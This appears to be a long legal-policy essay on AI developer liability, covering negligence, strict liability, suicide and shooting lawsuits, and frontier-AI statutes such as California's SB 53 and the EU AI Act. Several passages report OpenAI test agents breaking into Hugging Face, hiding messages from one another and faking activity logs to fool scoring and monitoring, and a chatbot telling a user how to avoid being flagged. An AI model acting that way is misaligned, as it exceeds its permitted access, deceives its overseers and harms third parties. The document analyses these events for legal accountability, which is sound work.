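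It is less clear whether a safety duty is owed to Hugging Face's users. They include more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for strange activity. It later found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was a set of solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. The owners of those datasets have their own complaint. The other users spent perhaps ten minutes replacing a token, and courts rarely treat a small inconvenience as an injury. Under Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf*, they also cannot sue over a wrong done to Hugging Face.

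Agents that could break into Hugging Face might have broken into a bank or a hospital, a possibility Forlini also raises. If OpenAI carelessly exposed a hospital's patients to that risk but they were not harmed, it is not obvious whether OpenAI wronged them or only risked wronging them.

On the will theory, nobody now owes a duty to people not yet born, because they cannot insist on it or waive it. The interest theory can include them. American courts already let a child sue over an injury suffered in the womb, and agents could plant a flaw in medical software in 2026 that injures someone born in 2030. But the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large events change who meets whom and which children they have. People born after an AI catastrophe might not have existed without it, so they could not easily complain that it made them worse off. The Hugging Face attack has no known effects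 lasting enough to injure future people, so at most it exposed them to a risk. A duty to the public as a body avoids this problem, because a political community continues as its members change.

### Whether risk alone is a wrong

American courts usually reject negligence claims from people who were only put at risk. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) discusses Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, and in 1997 the Supreme Court rejected his claims for emotional distress and the cost of medical checks. In 2008, Oregon's highest court rejected a smoker's claim because a higher chance of lung cancer was not yet an injury. Goldberg and Zipursky defend this pattern, arguing that a tort is complete only when the risked harm occurs.

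Claire Finkelstein disagrees. In *Is risk a harm?* (2003), she starts from cases such as a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing and hits none of them. She argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, on a par with physical injury. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher at Rutgers, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to autonomy. He thinks that imposing a risk on someone narrows her safe options, just as a trap hidden in a field takes away some of a walker's safe paths across, even if she happens to miss it and whether or not she ever finds out.

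The best-known critic is Stephen Perry of the University of Pennsylvania (not Ronen Perry of Haifa, Adar's co-author). A student essay in Lex Loci (2013) summarizes his objection. If the world is deterministic, who will fall ill is already settled at the moment of exposure. An observer with full information could then separate the exposed people who will be injured from those who won't, and the second group would have lost nothing. On this view, risk reflects what people don't know and sets back nobody's interests. Finkelstein replies that the objection matters only if outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute.

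Perry's objection is strong against the idea that risk is a harm. A patient in a hospital that the agents never approached had the same July she would have had anyway, and the lost options Oberdiek describes seem to matter little if she was never going to use them. But the objection is much weaker against the idea that risk can be a wrong. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. Whether she wronged him is a separate question from whether she harmed him, since one can think that Adam lost nothing and that Beth still treated him in a way he was entitled not to be treated. Duties also have to guide people before they know how things will turn out.

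Only unreasonable risk can count as a wrong, because otherwise everyone who drives to work would wrong every pedestrian they pass. Adar and Perry accept that limit and would let people sue over foreseeable, unreasonable risk even when nobody gets hurt. They argue that negligence law is inconsistent without this change, because it calls careless conduct a "breach of duty" but does nothing about the breach unless someone is hurt. They also think it wasteful to wait for an injury that a court could prevent. The second argument is stronger for frontier AI. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a later lawsuit adds little deterrence against the very worst accidents.

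On the other side, Scheuerman argues in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* that neither utilitarian nor justice-based theories support compensating people for risk alone. That seems right, at least when many people each bear a small risk. If 18 million users could each sue over a small chance of injury, the legal fees would far exceed what the claims were worth. But Buckley also could not have obtained a court order to stop the exposure while it was going on, and that is much harder to defend.

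### Complaint, forgiveness and remedy

*Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that the person to whom a duty was owed is the proper one to receive an apology and redress, and the one who can forgive. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, used something like that standing in July. TechSpot reported that he asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for people building cyber defenses, instead of damages. Most of that redress would go to strangers, but a wronged party may request redress that benefits others.

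He could not forgive OpenAI on behalf of Modal's customer or the public. Hugging Face's claim also may not stay under its present leaders' control. In September Nvidia announced that it was buying the company for about $13 billion. Once the purchase is complete, Nvidia, which reportedly makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, will decide whether to press a claim against OpenAI. An attorney general can also settle a state's case, but a settlement only ends the case and does not forgive anything on anyone's behalf.

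The appropriate remedy also depends on who is owed the duty. Money can compensate a victim for a loss, while a court order or a fine is better suited to a danger to everyone. In late September, a public interest law group, not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI over the attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants to prevent future attacks and quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit is without merit.

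In an interview with CBS News, Delangue also called for a rule requiring companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents so that everyone can learn from the attacks. A company could break that rule without injuring anybody. There would then be no victim to apologize to or compensate, and only an official could enforce the rule unless the legislature let private people sue.

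## The duty to take reasonable care, and liability without fault

A person injured by a developer can sue, usually for negligence, without waiting for an official to act or a new statute to pass. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a breach, so a developer might have to pay even if it took every sensible precaution. Scholars and campaigners disagree about which rule suits AI.

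### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A developer's duty of care to the people it foreseeably puts at risk mostly covers only physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a customer. The customer has lost only money, so ordinary negligence law gives her no claim. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents do nothing that would be a crime, or an intentional wrong such as fraud, if a person did it. This rule could help Hugging Face, which might otherwise have to argue that rebuilding compromised machines counts as repairing damaged property.

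Whether a company breached its duty depends on what a reasonable company would have done. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI had the technology to block conversations about self-harm. They say it used this technology on requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on these conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this is strong evidence of breach, because a company that already uses a safeguard elsewhere can't easily argue that it was impractical. OpenAI would face the same problem in a suit over the Hugging Face attack, because it had a monitoring system that it didn't use.

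Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was foreseeable enough for holding the company responsible to be fair. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a jury would have to decide whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had blocked the conversation. The last element, damage, is not in doubt in a case about a death.

The Raine case has not reached a jury. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven others so that one court could manage them together (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The lawyers' request for that order covered eight of the twelve cases, and five of those eight concerned deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By early December no ruling on the merits had been reported.

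The plaintiffs have also pleaded strict liability for defective products. In *Raine* they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service, and product liability doesn't cover services.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came closest to settling that question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. Both are partly right, because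 the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, and did so before anyone had presented evidence. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so it never went to trial.

### When a company must guard against other people's acts

American law usually holds the shooter responsible for a shooting, and rarely anyone who failed to stop it. The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the therapist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable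 care to protect the likely victim. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for planning gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that seven families sued in April and thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Canadian police, but that the company's public relations chief and his team overruled them. OpenAI calls the claim about its public relations chief absolutely false.

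The plaintiffs need a court to extend *Tarasoff* from therapists to OpenAI, which has an enormous number of users and knows most of them far less well than a therapist knows a patient. A broad duty to report would also lead companies to send the police many private conversations, most of them from people who would never hurt anyone. But the therapists in *Tarasoff* raised much the same objections about confidentiality and false alarms, and lost. OpenAI also had more warning than most strangers would, since, on the plaintiffs' account, its staff had read the conversations and judged the danger to be real.

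A later California case may hurt the plaintiffs more. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood, because the county could not tell whom to warn. OpenAI closed the shooter's first account because she had talked about attacking a famous shopping mall, according to a Mother Jones report described in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that was the only target she named, a warning would have had to go to the police, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the police would have stopped an attack on a different place eight months later.

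They could also argue that OpenAI made the danger worse, because a company that does so owes ordinary care whether or not it has a special relationship with anyone. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter she could avoid being flagged again by presenting her violent scenarios as fiction. If the model's replies helped her plan or encouraged her, OpenAI made the danger worse in addition to failing to make a phone call.

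The public will soon be able to judge some of this from the chat logs. On December 3 a federal judge in California ordered most of them released, except for a few details such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court will unseal them on December 8 but has yet to decide whether it should hear the cases. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

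Other cases raise the same problem. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Another suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April a federal judge let a separate suit on behalf of the son's estate go ahead as well, because whether the model encouraged violence toward others is a different question from whether it encouraged suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

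### Blaming the machine

Since January 2026, a California statute called AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In a California suit over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI therefore could not avoid liability merely by showing that its agents chose the target themselves.

AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and the defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. The defendant may not argue that the agents acted on their own. That ban could be hard to enforce, because a good lawyer can make most of the same argument by claiming that no reasonable company would have predicted what the agents did, which is allowed.

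### How much care is reasonable

Learned Hand, the judge who decided the tugboat case, later gave negligence its best-known formula. In 1947 he had to decide whether the owner of a barge moored in New York harbor should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that an owner is careless not to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

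In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to run a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss is $100 million. A precaution costing $50 million would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $10 million. Because the precaution costs less than the $90 million in expected harm it prevents, a developer that skips it is negligent under Hand's test.

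Now suppose that the developer can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. Someone else bears the other $80 billion, and the developer's own sums look quite different:

| Whose expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's together | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| The developer's, under strict liability | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |
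| The developer's, under negligence | $20 million | nothing | $20 million |

A developer that cares only about money will not spend $50 million to save $18 million, so it skips the precaution. Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive here than strict liability because a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. For example, the developer would take a $15 million precaution that halved the risk under negligence, where it saves $20 million, but not under strict liability, where it saves only $10 million. So strict liability can produce less care than negligence when the possible loss is more than the company is worth.

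The calculation is simple because its probabilities are invented. Nobody can say whether a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and the answer to Hand's question depends on which it is. Hand later conceded that courts can seldom put numbers on these factors.

### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the foundation for AI liability, partly because it is broad. It covers tests inside a company, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the theft of a model. Product liability would miss both because it depends on a company having sold or distributed something.

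Ramakrishnan's other main argument concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a model good at finding software flaws would do $500 million of good, mostly by making everyone's computers safer, and that criminals would use it to do $100 million of damage. The developer earns $50 million from it. If the developer must pay for all the damage, it loses money and keeps the model to itself, even though the public would be better off with it. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless, and a jury can count the benefits when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

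The argument is good for ordinary misuse but weaker for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable only when their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack would fall far below those thresholds. If developers published a model's weights, they would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable harm from it for five years after release. Injured people and the state's attorney general could sue.

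*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. Judges already impose strict liability for such activities because these remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Without legislation, judges might not extend the rule to AI, because they are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

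Ramakrishnan offers a narrower solution to that last problem. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer from the model's behavior alone that the developer was careless. The victim would not need an expert to explain which step in training went wrong. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

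The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a stronger case for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He argues that there may be no known way to make a very capable model safe, so a developer that takes every reasonable precaution can still impose an enormous risk. Juries in negligence cases tend to ask whether the company left out a particular safeguard, and are much less likely to ask whether it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability the company has to ask itself that question, because it will pay for the harm however careful it was.

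But the developer will pay only what it has, and the model bill doesn't require insurance. Weil proposes requiring companies to carry insurance and awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the developer now ignores an expected cost of $80 million, which is a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing the $80 billion it could never pay. Suppose that 1 test in 100 causes a small accident through the same kind of failure, whether or not the developer takes the precaution. If a court then charged an extra $8 billion to a developer that skipped the precaution, and an extra $800 million to one that took it, their expected bills would rise by $80 million and $8 million respectively. The precaution would then save the developer $72 million more than before, for a total of $90 million, which equals what it saves everyone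 combined.

Punitive damages for near misses would make the developer pay while it still has money. But a court would have to put a dollar figure on a catastrophe that didn't happen, using a probability that nobody knows. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will seldom be constitutional, so an $8 billion award over a $10 million accident would probably not survive an appeal. Even so, a rough penalty for a near miss seems better than none.

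In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, instead proposed protecting developers certified by a private body from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a developer liable for all of them might severely limit the model or withhold it. Ball also objects to courts making AI policy one accident at a time. He has a point about unpredictability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that states already differ widely on whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and they expect states to differ on AI too.

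A user who commits a crime with a model often cannot pay for the damage, and the developer may be the only party that could have prevented the harm. Negligence law already excuses a developer that took reasonable care. Broader protection from liability for certified developers therefore mostly helps those that did not take reasonable care, unless the certifier demands at least as much care as a court would.

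Ramakrishnan raises a worry that applies to every form of liability. The threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from testing for dangers, because finding one creates evidence against it. Another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, tries to correct this. Courts would consider poor testing when deciding whether a model was defective, and developers would have to keep their test results for six years or risk a court holding the missing results against them. Developers would face more legal risk for not testing, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the company ought to have run a particular missing test. Ramakrishnan concludes that the country also needs regulators, or neutral experts, who can check that developers are investigating risks before anyone gets hurt.

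### The European rules

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still deciding. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. They also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, a rule close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for America.

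The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, and only individuals can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim, and neither could someone harmed by a model that its developer was still testing and had never put on the market. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the science of the time, although member states may remove that defense. It could protect AI developers broadly, since they often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

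The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of these gaps by helping people who sue over carelessness. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Member states and the European Parliament did not agree on the directive, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

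### Who decides what was reasonable

"Reasonable care" is open-ended, so someone has to decide what it requires. In America, judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the company breached it.

Judges can end a whole class of claims by finding that the defendant owed no duty. In 2026 California's Supreme Court held that drug makers have no duty to bring an allegedly safer drug to market sooner, a decision discussed in Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. An AI developer might cite it if someone complains that it had not released a safer model.

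If a judge allows a case to go to trial, twelve or fewer jurors with no technical training may assess the design of a product used by millions. A California jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. In June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding substantial evidence that the design of Instagram itself had harmed her, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

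Jurors also judge a developer's precautions already knowing that harm occurred. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave two groups the same evidence about a city's flood risk. About a quarter of those deciding in advance whether the city should pay for a precaution thought a flood likely enough to justify it. Of those told that a flood then happened, 57 percent thought the city negligent for not paying. A developer could likewise take care that seemed reasonable at the time and be found negligent years later.

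The industry also has some influence over the standard of care, because juries treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable. There are so few frontier developers that a handful of safety teams could set the standard for all of them. Under the tugboat ruling, following common practice is not a complete defense, but a plaintiff trying to prove that every developer does too little will need experts, and many of the best-informed experts work for the developers.

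Most claims settle before a verdict, usually in private, so other companies learn roughly what a case costs but not what the defendant should have done. If the Tumbler Ridge families settle as Megan Garcia did, no judge or jury will decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

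## Duties written by legislatures

A legislature can set duties for every frontier developer before anyone gets hurt, and can name an official to enforce them. Three American states and the European Union have done so. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has bound the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

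The California, New York and Illinois laws have a lot in common. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the changes as introduced that January, defines a frontier model and a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also defines both terms in almost the same words.

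| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Same, but with no whistleblower section; also register with the state | Same as California, plus registration and a yearly outside audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, guard against theft, report serious incidents |
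| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office writes rules | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
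| Can private persons sue? | Only employees who suffer retaliation | No | No | Not under the Act |

The operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The state laws also require smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, but they set no fine for failing to report.

### A standard the developer writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every release, then skips the test. A claim under contract, deception or negligence law would require showing a bargain, a misled customer or an injury, but under SB 53 the attorney general only has to show that the developer made the promise and didn't keep it.

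The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. A developer that left one out would break the law, but it only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The developer decides where to set the thresholds, which tests to run and what to do when a model fails them, and the statute never requires it to stop, however dangerous the model is. A company that promises to "consider additional safeguards" has covered the subject with a promise that is hard to break.

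The developer can also amend the framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A company whose model crosses a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, continue working, and publish its explanation up to 30 days later. This is still better than before, when the company owed no explanation.

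A developer could also avoid enforcement of its most demanding promises by keeping them in a separate document. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new laws and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical threshold for hacking. The company could argue that only the newer document binds it. The attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that both documents fit this definition. No court has ruled on this.

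There are decent reasons to let companies write the standard. The developers know their models best, and a test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have each written their own plan for controlling contamination, but federal inspectors visit the plants and can stop production. SB 53 has no inspectors, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, has the same worry. At a hearing in August 2026 she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

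Illinois tried to fix this with audits, which California left to separate bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, give it the unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

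### What the developer can't write away

Some duties don't depend on the framework. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

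SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, California's attorney general doesn't have to connect a false statement to consumers' choices, so a lie about how a company monitors its internal tests could break the law even if no customer cares about monitoring.

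The whistleblower rules matter most where there are no audits, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This is a directed duty, and the employee can sue over it. She must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

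But the rules cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found the OpenAI agents' message board while fixing a server might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The rules also don't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not the provisions about employees' lawsuits, and its act creates no private right of action. An employee fired there would probably have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act.

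### The European approach

The AI Act puts more of the standard in the law itself. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them by state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. A developer can't escape those duties by writing a lax framework, because the Commission decides whether the developer has met them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The state laws give no official a comparable power.

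The EU AI Act's terms "state of the art" and "systemic risk" are vague, so in 2025 independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission then endorsed. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

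The code returns much of the rule-writing to companies, since each drafts its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. But each company must give its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can dispute it.

### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office's public comments did not go through the law clause by clause, but most of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

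| What counts as a critical safety incident | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights and no injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
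| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior | Open to argument |

The state's conclusion looks weakest on the last clause, which covers deception. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in that clause, and only if they were designed to elicit deception. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

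OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, which isn't a safety control, and that a break-in with little lasting damage doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. I find this hard to accept when hundreds of agents attacked another company together, though a court might accept it.

A report would not have changed much. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and OpenAI told the public two days after its internal alert. The report would have been confidential, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and the state publishes only anonymized yearly totals, starting in 2027. The law also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. An earlier warning would have been more useful. An OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but nobody had been hurt then either.

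New York's and Illinois's laws would have made no difference even if they had been in force. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to the same four kinds of incident. New York's original law was broader, covering events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. If the legislature had left it unchanged, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to New York. The new state office can still add reporting requirements by regulation.

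In Europe the answer is less clear. The AI Act requires reports of incidents that cause death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among other things. The code gives its signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

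The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, since an agency that receives too many trivial reports might miss an important one. But the law draws the line in the wrong place. If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to tell the state. Airlines and pilots report near misses because these show what is about to go wrong. A reporting rule is less necessary for a disaster that kills 50 people, which will be in the news anyway.

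Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would also have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI opposed that bill too, but since the attack it has called for a stronger SB 53.

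### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the securities filing that Fortune reported. That is about $185 million a day, so the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in roughly eight minutes. If following its framework delayed a product and cost the company even one percent of a day's revenue, breaking the framework and paying the fine would be cheaper.

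The fine applies to each violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. Even if each of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October had been a separate violation, California could have collected at most $19 million under the law.

Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. For a company that earned as much every quarter as Anthropic did in its last one, that would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum penalty. The Act uses the previous year's turnover, so a company growing as fast as Anthropic would owe less, but still far more than any state could collect under these laws.

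A developer has reasons to comply besides the fine. A proven violation would hurt its reputation with customers and investors, and might help an injured person show that it had been careless. In California, it could also support an unfair competition claim. But these pressures depend on somebody finding the violation, and small fines give an attorney general little reason to spend years looking for one.

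### The free speech challenge

Laws that require companies to publish information can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is making this argument against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data. The company sued in December 2025, and a judge refused to block the law while the case continued. It appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

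Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on how skeptically the judges examine the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive and which would require California to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The trial judge applied an intermediate test. California wants the most lenient test, which courts use when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. If the Ninth Circuit chose strict scrutiny, SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois would also be in danger.

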